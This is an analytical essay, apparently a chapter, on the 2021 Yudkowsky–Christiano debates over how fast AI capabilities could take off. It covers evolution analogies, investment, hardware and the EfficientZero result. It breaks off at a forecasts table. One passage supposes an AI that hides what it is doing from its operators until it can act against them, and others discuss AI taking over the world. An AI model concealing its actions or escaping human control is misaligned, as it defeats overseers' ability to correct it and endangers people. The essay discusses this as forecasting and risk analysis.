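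This concession removes one argument against a fast takeoff, that the economy has never accelerated so abruptly. Farming, one of the two great accelerations in economic history, probably failed Christiano's test, although the other passed. But the concession is much weaker support for foom. Farming took thousands of years to transform the world economy and involved a great many people in different places, so output can accelerate abruptly by this measure without any one group taking over.

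In the same comments, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about 30 percent. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. The remaining 70 percent was not all slow takeoff, because he gave similar probabilities to several other outcomes. For example, AI might never produce explosive change, or a single power might take control and stop economic growth before output ever doubled in four years.

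## Yudkowsky against "Takeoff Speeds", September 2021

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in full three and a half years after it appeared. At Richard Ngo's request, he spent most of the afternoon and evening of 14 September 2021 typing objections into a chatroom, section by section. Christiano joined him at 10:15 that night, and they argued until after midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. MIRI published the first log on 22 November (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). The two often fail to understand each other in it, and Yudkowsky openly despairs, but the log contains his most detailed reply to the gradualist case.

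### Precursors and their effects

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim but thought the second did not follow. He wrote that one can nearly always find a precursor afterwards, but that it may have had almost no effect. For example, an hour before the first atomic pile became critical, it was nearly critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane.

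Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 percent of Amazon's value. He said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example was again chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but little of the human effect on the world.

Yudkowsky argues that a technology's design determines what it can do, which in turn determines its effect on the world. At either step, a small change can produce an abrupt jump. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, and AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go. At the second step, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing, because they would catch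 it. Once it can hide everything, it can act.

Yudkowsky's other reason was self-improvement. A laboratory might use one generation of AI for minor experiments and set the next to work on its own design. If the results were exciting, the researchers might add ten times the computing power and get something far more general. He stressed that his argument did not depend on this story. It required only a possible case in which a precursor had 95 percent of the code but far less than 95 percent of the effect.

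These examples refute the claim that a near-complete precursor must have a large effect, but Christiano needed only the weaker claim that it usually does when the technology is valuable. Amazon and Bitcoin are also poor tests of that claim. A company almost as good as the market leader may have few customers because people prefer the leader, even if its service would have been very useful had the leader not existed. The atomic pile is a better test because its threshold was physical and had nothing to do with rivals.

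### What evolution's success implies about design

Christiano had said that chimpanzees were useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Yudkowsky thought they were useless because their intelligence was not general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors ever practised, so natural selection could not have selected for skill in each subject separately. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet they also enabled humans to build nuclear power stations.

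Yudkowsky inferred that a small addition to some brain designs produces a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a limited number since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. In terms of the earlier equation, the human case is evidence that r, the improvement within reach, can be very large.

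This is a good reply to the idea that a change in selection makes the human case irrelevant. But it concerns which designs are possible, and Christiano's forecast depends on the order in which developers find them. They might first build less general systems that greatly affect the economy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, had already opened a different route. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games, had broad but shallow abilities. He considered them more general than an animal at a comparable stage, though less deep than a chimpanzee. He objected to claiming to know from this that such systems would double the economy before anyone found something deeper.

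A week later, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much of his view depended on human brains having better algorithms rather than just being larger. Yudkowsky replied that if evolution had just kept adding more of the same, with predictable returns, intelligence would be less dangerous by default. Christiano thought something close to this had happened. He guessed that the main difference between humans and chimpanzees was brain size, or changes that usually go with size.

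Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and to large dinosaurs, which could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of their energy. He thought that if size were enough, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that intelligence may have brought dinosaurs only modest benefits. Christiano added that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile had probably appeared long before humans split from chimpanzees.

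In his second log with Christiano, Yudkowsky conceded that his dinosaur argument did not require a major new algorithm after that split. He still expected many smaller changes, because he doubted that extra synapses alone would have helped so much, but he had no calculation ready to support this. If Christiano is right about brain size, the human case is weak evidence that one late insight transforms a mind. It is still evidence that scaling up a working design can have an enormous effect, and AI developers were already scaling up their designs very quickly.

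### Smoothness as the starting assumption

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was that Christiano never argued for smooth progress in "Takeoff Speeds". In his reading, Christiano treated smoothness as the default, suggested ways each counterexample might not apply, and then returned to the default. Someone could write the opposite essay in the same way, by assuming a fast takeoff and finding possible flaws in every argument for a slow one.

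Yudkowsky called Christiano's treatment of evolution an argument from ignorance, because it showed that AI developers might get a different curve from evolution's but not that the curve would be smooth. He wanted Christiano to write down the relation between effort and results in hominid evolution, then explain how it would change when humans were doing the designing. He also objected to the Bayesian step, in which the plausibility of Christiano's explanation limits what anyone can learn from the human case, replying that theories invented to explain away a few awkward cases often aren't very plausible to begin with.

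The complaint is only partly fair. Christiano did defend his default by arguing that crowded fields leave few large, easy gains to find. He said in the second log that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and hardly any resembled what Yudkowsky expected from AI. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence for this than Yudkowsky acknowledged. But Yudkowsky was right that there is an unstated assumption about timing in the word "before". A system that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but the gap could be five years or five days.

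Yudkowsky tried to estimate from human history how long AI would stay mediocre at improving itself. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is almost nothing on an evolutionary timescale, and he translated it as a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar conversion, mapping 500 million years of animal evolution onto the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans last about one year, and Yudkowsky's 10,000 years last about half a day. Alexander called his own comparison very unlikely and forced. There is no reason the two histories should run at proportional speeds, so neither conversion can settle how long the mediocre stage lasts.

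Yudkowsky's most useful challenge was to ask for a concrete example of an AI general enough to double the economy in four years, and for an explanation of why nobody would turn it into something far more general during that time. The best example he could invent was a language model that persuaded voters to accept open borders and more housing. Christiano expected more ordinary progress, with poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones, and gradual gains in factories, robots, solar panels and data centres.

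This part of the argument continued in the comments, where Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language models' scores on a standard text-prediction test. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The blogger Gwern replied that nobody could have worked out from that graph what GPT-3 would be able to do. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that a smooth curve is little help if nobody knows where on it the important abilities will appear. Christiano offered to make gradualist forecasts about jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose, and wanted him to propose something else if none of these captured what mattered.

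Yudkowsky complained in his commentary that people kept finding gradualist essays comforting and that he did not know how to stop them. This time he had some success. One reader polled 35 others on a scale from 1 (complete agreement with Christiano) to 9 (complete agreement with Yudkowsky), and according to Alexander, the median moved from 5 to 7. The sample was small, and the respondents had finished a very long transcript on a site where Yudkowsky is popular.

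### The objection to measuring by world output

Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's definition of takeoff. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. If an AI that consumed the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling of output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

His reason was that laws and bureaucracy hold back growth more than a shortage of cleverness does. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but then waited years for permission to sell it. Rich countries could produce far more if they admitted more workers and allowed more building, but they choose not to, and he saw no reason they would let AIs build the houses. A car that drives itself safely in 99 percent of situations is worth almost nothing unless someone builds a city for such cars.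 World output is also the sum of thousands of products, each with its own bottlenecks, so a huge improvement in one barely changes the total. A sufficiently powerful AI, he argued, would not have to overcome these obstacles, because it could start its own economy.

Christiano and Cotra replied that he had chosen the wrong industries, since nobody expected explosive growth to begin with housing or medicine. They said it could begin in chip-making, shipping, manufacturing and research, where companies can often adopt better software without asking a regulator. Google, for example, was already using machine learning to share work among its chips. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries are already remarkably consistent in making the same mistakes.

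Yudkowsky was more interested in computing hardware. If the production of computing capacity made up 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled, total output would rise by less than 10 percent, but he would regard the quadrupling as part of a foom. Christiano guessed that hardware, software and the research behind them would make up 10 to 20 percent of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement.

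Output in those industries is a better test of their disagreement than world output, which depends on both what AI can do and what people allow it to do. If regulators restrict AI for years and then lose control of it, Christiano's test will show a fast takeoff even if AI's abilities improved smoothly.

### When AI overtakes human researchers

In the live discussion, Christiano focused on when AI becomes better than people at improving AI. He expected AI's usefulness in each field to rise gradually until it matched that of humans. He estimated the length of takeoff from there by asking how long AI would need to become twice as useful. Current progress suggested about a year, not weeks. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He compared this with culture,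 which he thought had overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

In the simplest version of his model, AI's abilities double every year while people do the research. When AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

If nothing interrupted this series, the whole takeoff would end one year after the crossover. Christiano thought a more gradual version was more likely, because people and AI working together should be faster than AI alone, so research would speed up well before AI could do it alone. Even his simplest version ends very quickly, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the last months than about how much warning people would get before them.

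Yudkowsky said he could not translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms. He asked when hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what should go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task was falling, or how the quality of results on a fixed budget was changing. Yudkowsky liked the first idea but did not think it obviously measured anything important.

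Yudkowsky then asked whether research would count as twice as fast if journal editors still took just as long to approve papers. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including any such delays. He added that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. This exception matters because Yudkowsky expected institutions to behave much like this, though he was thinking of the wider economy.

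Christiano's other argument was about the order in which systems appear. If one system could foom in a day, he said, there would have been a system years earlier that could foom in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off. On 21 September he guessed that the time an AI would need to foom was halving about every year. Starting from a system that needs only two hours, one can then work out when slower ones would have appeared:

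| Time needed to foom | How long before the two-hour system |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 13 years |
| 1 month | 8.5 years |
| 1 day | 3.6 years |

On these figures, a two-year foom would finish more than a decade before anyone could build the two-hour system. But if the time halved every day instead of every year, the two-hour system would arrive 13 days after the two-year system, when the two-year system would have achieved almost nothing. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system must come first and disputed only whether it would come more than two years earlier.

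Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what happens when AI first becomes able to improve itself without help. Until then, the time it would take to foom is infinite. Yudkowsky expected that time to become fairly short at that point, while Christiano expected it to start out very long and then decline steadily. Christiano thought this was probably their main disagreement. He thought people might already be able to build an AI that would eventually foom, but so slowly that nobody had a reason to try.

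Yudkowsky relied here on his chain-reaction model, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different results. But crossing that threshold does not by itself make growth fast. Alexander also objected that partial help with research is clearly possible, since interns do much of the work in some laboratories even though they could not run a project alone. He concluded that predicting a long gap in which better AI brings no benefit, followed by a sudden leap, requires its own evidence.

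### Crowded fields

Christiano expected the largest jumps in fields where few people had worked. He thought DeepMind had made such a jump in Go because it was a large laboratory entering a field of small teams and individual programmers. He expected AI research to be very different by the time AI became dangerous, because companies would have invested trillions of dollars in it and already found most of the easy improvements.

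He initially thought that jump was worth only a few years of progress, but he changed his mind on 21 September after working through the numbers. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012, and Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaGo Zero about 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered this to about ten years to allow for better hardware and flaws in the ratings. He also said that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed in the same way, but he thought such jumps became much rarer as a technology grew more important.

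Yudkowsky replied that a large field can still contain possibilities that nobody is exploring. Governments were spending vast sums on weapons when physicists built the first atomic bomb, and many people were working on transport when the Wright brothers flew. In 2015 other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people was using a large company's specialised chips to build anything like AlphaGo. Christiano answered that few people had cared about playing Go well, but a great many would be looking for any AI that gave them overwhelming power.

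Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was thinking of AI as an innovation and Christiano was thinking of it as an industry. Christiano argued that innovations such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane start out weak and turn into industries as people improve them. Nuclear weapons were still the closest to an exception, but the country that first built them accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

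Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned the premise in a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He asked readers to suppose there is an algorithm that could do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the world, so he did not see how we could learn this from a general rule that innovations have small effects. The rule does provide a starting probability, since such algorithms have to exist before anyone can find them and past searches have rarely found anything comparable. But it is weaker evidence about a kind of technology that nobody has built before.

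### The argument from secrets

On 15 September Yudkowsky added that Christiano's forecast required AI development to contain no important secrets, which he now took to be the essay's central assumption. The investor Peter Thiel uses "secrets" for things that people could find out but that few yet know, and he argues that innovators have to believe in them. For the forecast to hold, Yudkowsky thought, everyone with money would have to know which path led to powerful AI and how profitable it was, and invest as soon as each step became worthwhile. Otherwise someone could spend $1 billion on the right path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

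Yudkowsky compared this with dath ilan, a fictional world he had invented, where companies build vaccine factories before a pandemic because they have correctly calculated the profits. People on Earth had not done that before Covid. He had also read about the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles several weeks before share prices fell sharply. If markets with so many participants react late, he saw no reason to trust a much smaller group of AI investors to react early. Christiano was unimpressed, pointing out that the American market had drifted down 2.5 percent over two weeks and then dropped only another 1.5 percent.

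Competition doesn't always remove a lead, either. Christiano said that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost, and Yudkowsky remarked that this didn't sound like the kind of world Christiano described. Christiano explained that the market had until recently been too small to attract serious rivals, and predicted that Nvidia couldn't keep its prices so high.

Yudkowsky accepted that the path to powerful AI might not be a secret. It could lie in a direction that investors had already made profitable or, though this seemed less likely, at the center of the investment rush. He objected to people assuming this without saying how they knew it.

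A reader replied that Yudkowsky had made the gradualist position more extreme than it was. On the reader's account, slow takeoff rules out a single secret that takes the world straight from ordinary growth to rebuilding the solar system, but it allows many companies to find secrets worth a billion dollars each, which together make growth accelerate. This describes Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's version did. It also turns the argument into one about the size of individual discoveries, much like Hanson's 2011 question about how much any single insight could achieve.

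### What each side granted

Yudkowsky accepted part of Christiano's explanation of the rise of humans. He wrote that evolution had not been optimizing for generality, so we should expect progress toward it to look "at least somewhat different" when developers are optimizing for it. But he didn't accept that this progress would therefore be smooth. Alexander took this as a partial concession and thought Yudkowsky should stop relying so heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees. That is fair if the comparison is supposed to predict the pace of AI, but Yudkowsky also uses it to show that very general minds are possible, and the concession doesn't weaken that argument.

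He also found it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI would be weaker than a human, and he expected it to arrive before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee. But he thought takeoff could still be fast, because the developers could give the system a hundred times as much computing power, and it might already write code or do arithmetic far better than early humans could.

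Christiano opened the live discussion by saying that Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong, but in the other direction, saying that events had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he had predicted. This was also a claim of victory over Hanson, which Christiano did not accept. He thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the importance of the Go programs, and he objected to anyone taking credit for developments they had not forecast.

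Christiano said that his main change of mind that night was about whether Yudkowsky's view predicted sudden $100 billion products from little-known groups. He had assumed it did, because the view allowed such a group to build a world-ending AI. He now understood that regulation and general sluggishness could keep such an AI from earning much before it ended the world. This removed one of the few ways to test the view early. Christiano had changed his mind only about what the view predicts, though, and still called its underlying models of a sudden jump "bonkers".

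He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total research spending had never exceeded $100 billion and then jumped to $1 trillion in a single year. Competitors would then have little time to find the easy improvements before someone made a very large one. He put current research spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computing hardware, and expected the total to reach trillions.

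Yudkowsky said that a year of 10 percent world growth that clearly came from AI would be evidence for Christiano's view, although it was also possible under his own model. He considered spending of more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI to be weak evidence for Christiano. Spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, since he thought it was perhaps twenty times as likely if Christiano was right.

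Yudkowsky and Christiano found it harder to identify evidence that would support Yudkowsky's view early enough to be useful. Yudkowsky expected ordinary trends to continue until shortly before AI killed everyone, so he could not win most of the proposed bets before then. He was willing to predict that AI would go from weak to superhuman performance at particular tasks in less and less time, but Christiano also expected these periods to be shorter than they had been in chess and Go. They found a clearer disagreement only in the comments after publication, where they differed on how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

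## Humans, cheetahs and investors: the dialogue of November 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano had spent much of the autumn looking for something to bet on. On 4 November 2021 Yudkowsky proposed that they disagree about the past instead, because past events are concrete and people can often look up more details. In their logged discussion, they went back to human evolution.

Christiano had argued that the human jump happened because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI investors will be. In a new argument, Yudkowsky imagines that evolution had an investor and asks whether that would have changed the outcome.

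### An investor in speed

Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a product, G, that brains manufacture. G can make other things, but a small amount can't make anything better than what specialised competitors already have. In his example, humans had farms, cities and writing a thousand years ago, but cheetahs and peregrine falcons were still faster than any human. Humans became faster only once they had enough G to build engines.

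He then replaced the natural selection of cheetahs with the owner of a company, Cheetahs Inc., who can copy competitors and invest wherever returns are easy to predict. The owner wants speed, so they invest in better muscles and tendons. They may envy falcons, but they see nothing worth copying in humans, who are slow. Investing this way remains sensible until humans have almost won.

Christiano worked out how the comparison would apply to AI, and Yudkowsky agreed with his version:

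| Evolution | AI |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes cheetahs faster | People make robots more profitable |
| Natural selection makes hominids smarter | Other people make general AI more powerful |
| Cheetahs Inc. ignores humans because they are slow | Robot makers ignore general AI because it makes a poor robot |
| Humans eventually build cars | General AI eventually builds better robots |

Christiano expected heavy investment in whatever leads to powerful AI, with many firms improving it step by step. Yudkowsky concluded that investors might put their money into something else if general AI earned little until late. Factory robots were already valuable in 2021, but he placed them on the cheetah branch of technology. Money spent on them did not directly improve programs like MuZero, though both might use the same chips. If AI followed human history exactly, it would learn to build more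 profitable robots about an hour before it could take over the world, but Yudkowsky did not think this was the most likely timing.

In the comments, Gwern objected to Christiano's remark that nobody invests in better cheetahs. People have bred horses for speed for thousands of years, and the fastest quarter horses reach 55 miles an hour, against about 60 for a cheetah. Cars and aeroplanes then became much faster than both, so Gwern argued that anyone who had forecast the future of transport from the steady improvement of horses would have been badly wrong. Christiano answered that a faster-improving technology often overtakes an older one, and in another comment he listed early cars and solar power among the technologies that attracted heavy investment before they did so. The horse example therefore shows that investors can back the wrong technology, but it doesn't show that the right one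 will lack investment.

### Research instead of running

Christiano's main reply was that the comparison is about the wrong job. A human who outruns a cheetah corresponds to an AI that works as a better robot, but he wanted to know when AI will start replacing the people who design robots. He said evolution has no equivalent of this. Early hominids, however clever, could not help natural selection design better hominids, whereas an AI laboratory can use a mediocre system in its research as soon as the system is good enough to help.

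For this reason, Christiano could accept the two branches for the sake of argument and still reject the conclusion. He expected general AI to be mediocre before it was great, and thought the mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, mostly on AI itself. That would attract huge investment even if the system were very bad at controlling a robot. His best guess was that this would begin years before the most extreme changes. To agree with Yudkowsky, he would also have to believe that general AI would already be very close to a foom when it first became useful, or that investors would keep neglecting it almost until the foom.

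An AI that replaces humans in designing robots sounded to Yudkowsky like a sign that the world was about to end or had already ended. He had chosen the more modest job because he thought Christiano's view required AI to make early profits that investors would notice. Christiano expected profitable robots to exist and thought they would be enough to attract investment, but his argument did not depend on them.

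He identifies a real gap in the comparison, but his reply doesn't establish how long the mediocre stage will last. The history of AI development is much better evidence about that than the fossil record.

### Brains and bodies

Yudkowsky took Christiano's view to imply that humans should have been very successful at all sorts of animal activities long before farming. Christiano answered that human brains were very successful at them. They do little to make anyone run faster, but he thought they control bodies far better than other animals' brains do, with more dexterity, better navigation and better planning of movements. He claimed that a human brain in an elephant's body would, after some practice, beat an ordinary elephant without using tools.

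Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered whether their whole disagreement depended on it. He pointed out that wrestling a chimpanzee or attacking an elephant with bare hands is famously unwise, and concluded that brains help in such contests only when they can produce weapons. Christiano replied that elephants win because of their bodies, not their brains.

The argument about investors depends partly on whether the same kind of brain is good at both science and movement. If it is, the cheetah branch and the human branch are close together. Building a brain for a factory robot is then much like building one for research, and money spent on the first helps with the second. If the two jobs need different designs, investors can spend billions on robots and learn little about general AI.

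Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had much evidence. Christiano said he didn't know the subject well, but predicted that most experts on animal intelligence would agree with him. He was slightly afraid to ask them, because the bird researchers he had met tended to insist that humans were not special. If he were wrong, he would move somewhat toward Yudkowsky's view of the world, but that alone would not persuade him to expect a fast takeoff.

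### One winner

Before they discussed cheetahs, Yudkowsky asked whether human evolution looked, on the surface, more like his model than Christiano's. He compared humans to a single corporation that had "massively won the entire AGI race with zero competitors". Christiano conceded that the winner had taken far more than his own model suggested. He objected only to "zero competitors", because he thought humans had competitors tens of millions of years behind them. In a September log with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he had guessed that elephants might have produced a much smarter species within 100 million years if humans hadn't got there first, and that primates had beaten birds "by a hair".

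Christiano gave this concession little weight because AI companies, unlike species, can raise huge sums, hire large numbers of people and form coalitions. He expected large coalitions to beat small ones systematically.

Christiano's other reason was hardware. He guessed that a year of progress in AI software was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. A rival three years behind in software could then catch up by using eight times as many computers. Even a brilliant small team would therefore need enormous amounts of hardware to stay ahead, and would have to share its gains with whoever supplied it. He allowed that the people who wrote the software could take much of the money and influence if adding researchers did little to speed up innovation and some teams were far ahead of others.

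Yudkowsky thought the software industry had already refuted this model. He said that small teams often made better products than Microsoft between 1980 and 2000, and he blamed regulation for the later dominance of large companies. But a small team can make a better word processor than Microsoft without gaining power over anyone. His examples are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that large firms always innovate faster than against the claim that taking over the world requires more resources than a small team has.

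### Where the breakthrough came

In the cheetah argument, humans are the species in which the pieces of general intelligence came together. Cotra and Shulman had questioned in September whether the record supports this. By then Yudkowsky had allowed that the main innovation might be older than the split between humans and chimpanzees. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* continued the discussion. There Cotra asked why Yudkowsky still expected the decisive innovation in AI to lie in the future, when researchers might already have made it by inventing neural networks, or in the 1980s with backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a network's connections. The rest would then be scaling and routine improvement, as Christiano thought it had been for primates.

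She pressed the point in the next log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and Yudkowsky said she was treating two questions as one. The Wright brothers did not need a new kind of steel to build a machine that nobody could have predicted from the history of travel. Similarly, AI could arrive suddenly from familiar materials. Cotra thought Christiano would use the same flight differently. He would compare it to an early success like AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and compare AI's progress in 2021 to the decades of work that turned aeroplanes into an industry. Yudkowsky's answer leaves a sudden arrival possible, but it somewhat weakens the support he had drawn from the comparison with apes.

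Shulman supplied figures for Yudkowsky's puzzle about why elephants and dinosaurs never became intelligent. He said intelligence correlates with success at work at about 0.6 for scientists and doctors but only 0.2 for simple manual labour. The correlation might be 0.1 or less for an animal without hands, so selection for intelligence would be much weaker in elephants than in humans. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, so extra brain tissue is a smaller burden for it. Weaker selection therefore explains only part of the puzzle.

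Neuron counts explain more of it. Brain mass rises with about the 1.6th power of the number of neurons in rodents, and about the 1.1th power in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's brain is therefore about 40 times as heavy, but a primate's is only about 13 times as heavy. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which Shulman thought controlled the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, though the elephant's weighs twice as much.

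Shulman leaned towards the view that primates may have gained their advantage from better biological hardware instead of better algorithms, though he didn't find it fully satisfying. Among humans, brain volume correlates with mental ability at only 0.3 to 0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the differences in ability. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly as AI sped up research on its own hardware and software. A huge leap in algorithms at exactly the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", and he didn't think human brains were strong evidence for one.

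In a later log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger compared people who judge AI by the record of other technologies to someone who walks into a bookshop and worries that most shops don't sell books. He wanted to start from humans rather than steam engines, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once. Shah was unconvinced because he saw no reason to think a human brain was a different kind of thing from the neural networks people were already building.

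Yudkowsky also used the point of his 2008 dialogue between two observers against gradualists. He said that even 20,000 years ago, gradualists would have dismissed hominids because hominids could eat only what their surroundings provided. He thought that learning to increase their own food supply was a critical part of humans' later jump. Christiano replied that culture was already changing extraordinarily fast 20,000 years ago, and that anyone looking at the long trend would have expected something enormous within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at the time would have picked that trend. This is a serious problem for Christiano's method, because the right thing to measure is much easier to identify afterwards.

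A commenter on the log by Shulman and Yudkowsky wrote that Yudkowsky learns a great deal about AI from human evolution and little from other technologies, while Christiano does the opposite.

### Growth before human-level AI

Shulman also put figures to Christiano and Cotra's reply about regulation by going through the American economy industry by industry. Manufacturing, where companies were free to use robots, was worth trillions of dollars a year, finance over a trillion, and software close to half a trillion. Almost nobody regulated how companies wrote software. He thought very capable chatbots could more than double output by working in sales and coaching manual workers, even if other industries lagged behind.

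Like Yudkowsky, he expected an intelligence explosion within a year of broadly human-level AI. But he thought weaker systems would produce a lot of economic value before then, because advantages such as vast experience would make up for their poorer general intelligence.

Yudkowsky compared this to a recipe that lists cheerful ingredients but not "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". Shulman answered that past growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity, so a forecast based on them does too. That is a good answer if institutions handle AI about as badly as they handled earlier inventions, but Yudkowsky suspected they might do worse.

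### EfficientZero

The day before the cheetah argument, Yudkowsky showed Christiano a result that looked like a direct test of gradualism. EfficientZero, a new program from outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, while MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. If the two had played equally well, EfficientZero would have learned 2,000 times as efficiently. Yudkowsky knew that MuZero had probably ended up playing better, but he still wrote that the result, if true, seemed to be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view".

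The paper reported typical scores about 2.8 times as high as the previous best from the same amount of play. Yudkowsky thought comparing scores meant little, and Christiano agreed that they should ask how many frames the older program would need to catch up. Gwern estimated about four times as many. Christiano guessed that earlier programs had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain surprising. Together those gains come to 32-fold in three years, or about 3.2-fold a year on average.

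He also thought the improvement was fairly easy to explain. MuZero learned to predict how a game would develop and then searched through possible moves. It trained its predictions mainly on rewards and similar signals, which supply only a few numbers per frame. SPR, a program built by a small academic group, learned more from each frame because it predicted a much fuller description of what came next, but it didn't search. EfficientZero combined MuZero's search with SPR's fuller predictions.

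Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view required powerful AI to come from mainstream research, since large jumps could otherwise come from neglected areas like this one. Christiano said it did. He thought any research close to producing world-changing AI would attract more effort than language models did in 2021, and at least a thousand times as much as learning Atari games quickly did. He said he would be very surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

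Outsiders had not overtaken DeepMind, the leading laboratory. It soon published similar work, including a test in which a system combining the ideas Christiano had described learned about twice as efficiently as MuZero alone. The researcher Beth Barnes also heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the main idea earlier, before it focused on learning from little data, and had then ignored it for a while.

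Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the argument hadn't stopped as soon as the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky admitted he had first expected a tenfold to hundredfold gain, and agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. On 26 November he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning the outcome had been more probable on Christiano's view than on his own. Both agreed that it was a small point and that nobody had measured the gain properly. The paper's first author had told Yudkowsky that the team hadn't run the necessary comparison.

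Yudkowsky added that if progress is jerky, Christiano should still win small points in most weeks, while Yudkowsky should win back more every year or two. Suppose Christiano gives each new result a 10 percent chance of being a large jump and Yudkowsky gives it 20 percent. Each ordinary result multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while each jump doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. About six ordinary results therefore cancel one jump. A fair test needs a long list of results chosen in advance rather than a single exciting paper.

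### A gear or a dial

Karnofsky also asked how large a jump Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky said that a tenfold gain might be enough, but that it mattered more whether an innovation made some necessary step work for the first time. He was drafting a story in which Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, publishes a technique that looks like a 20 percent improvement. Another project then uses it to build an AI that can keep learning while it operates, which had not worked before.

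He compared this to adding a gear to a machine. Once enough pieces fit together, something new starts to happen, perhaps so slowly at first that people have to keep pushing it along, but later it builds up quickly, as human achievements did. He contrasted this with turning up a dial, so that everything happens 50 percent faster every year. The gear explains why hominids got so far before any other species had got a tenth as far, and the need for a large amount of G explains why they still couldn't outrun a cheetah.

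Gradual acceleration can still be fast, since an activity that speeds up by 50% every year is about 58 times as fast after ten years. Yudkowsky's view of an abrupt acceleration also allows for a period in which people and AI make progress together, as Christiano expected. They disagreed about how useful AI would be before the last necessary component was in place, and how long progress would depend on human effort afterwards.

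Karnofsky asked whether a group spending $1 million to $10 million a year might overtake laboratories spending over $1 billion. Yudkowsky still thought this possible, but he also conceded that it was no longer the most likely outcome. He believed that arguing with Hanson had made him "much too conservative" about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how early it would generalise, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. But many of the interesting recent results had come from groups using huge amounts of computing power, which had been much less true in 2008, so he thought that powerful AI, if it arrived soon, would probably come from such groups. That brought him closer to Christiano on who would build it, though not on how suddenly it would begin to work.

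## The forecasts and the comparisons tested, 2022 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on only one formal bet, but they made many looser forecasts in autumn 2021. Enough time has passed to check most of them.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants improve step by step and greatly speed up coding | Christiano, September 2021 | Largely correct |
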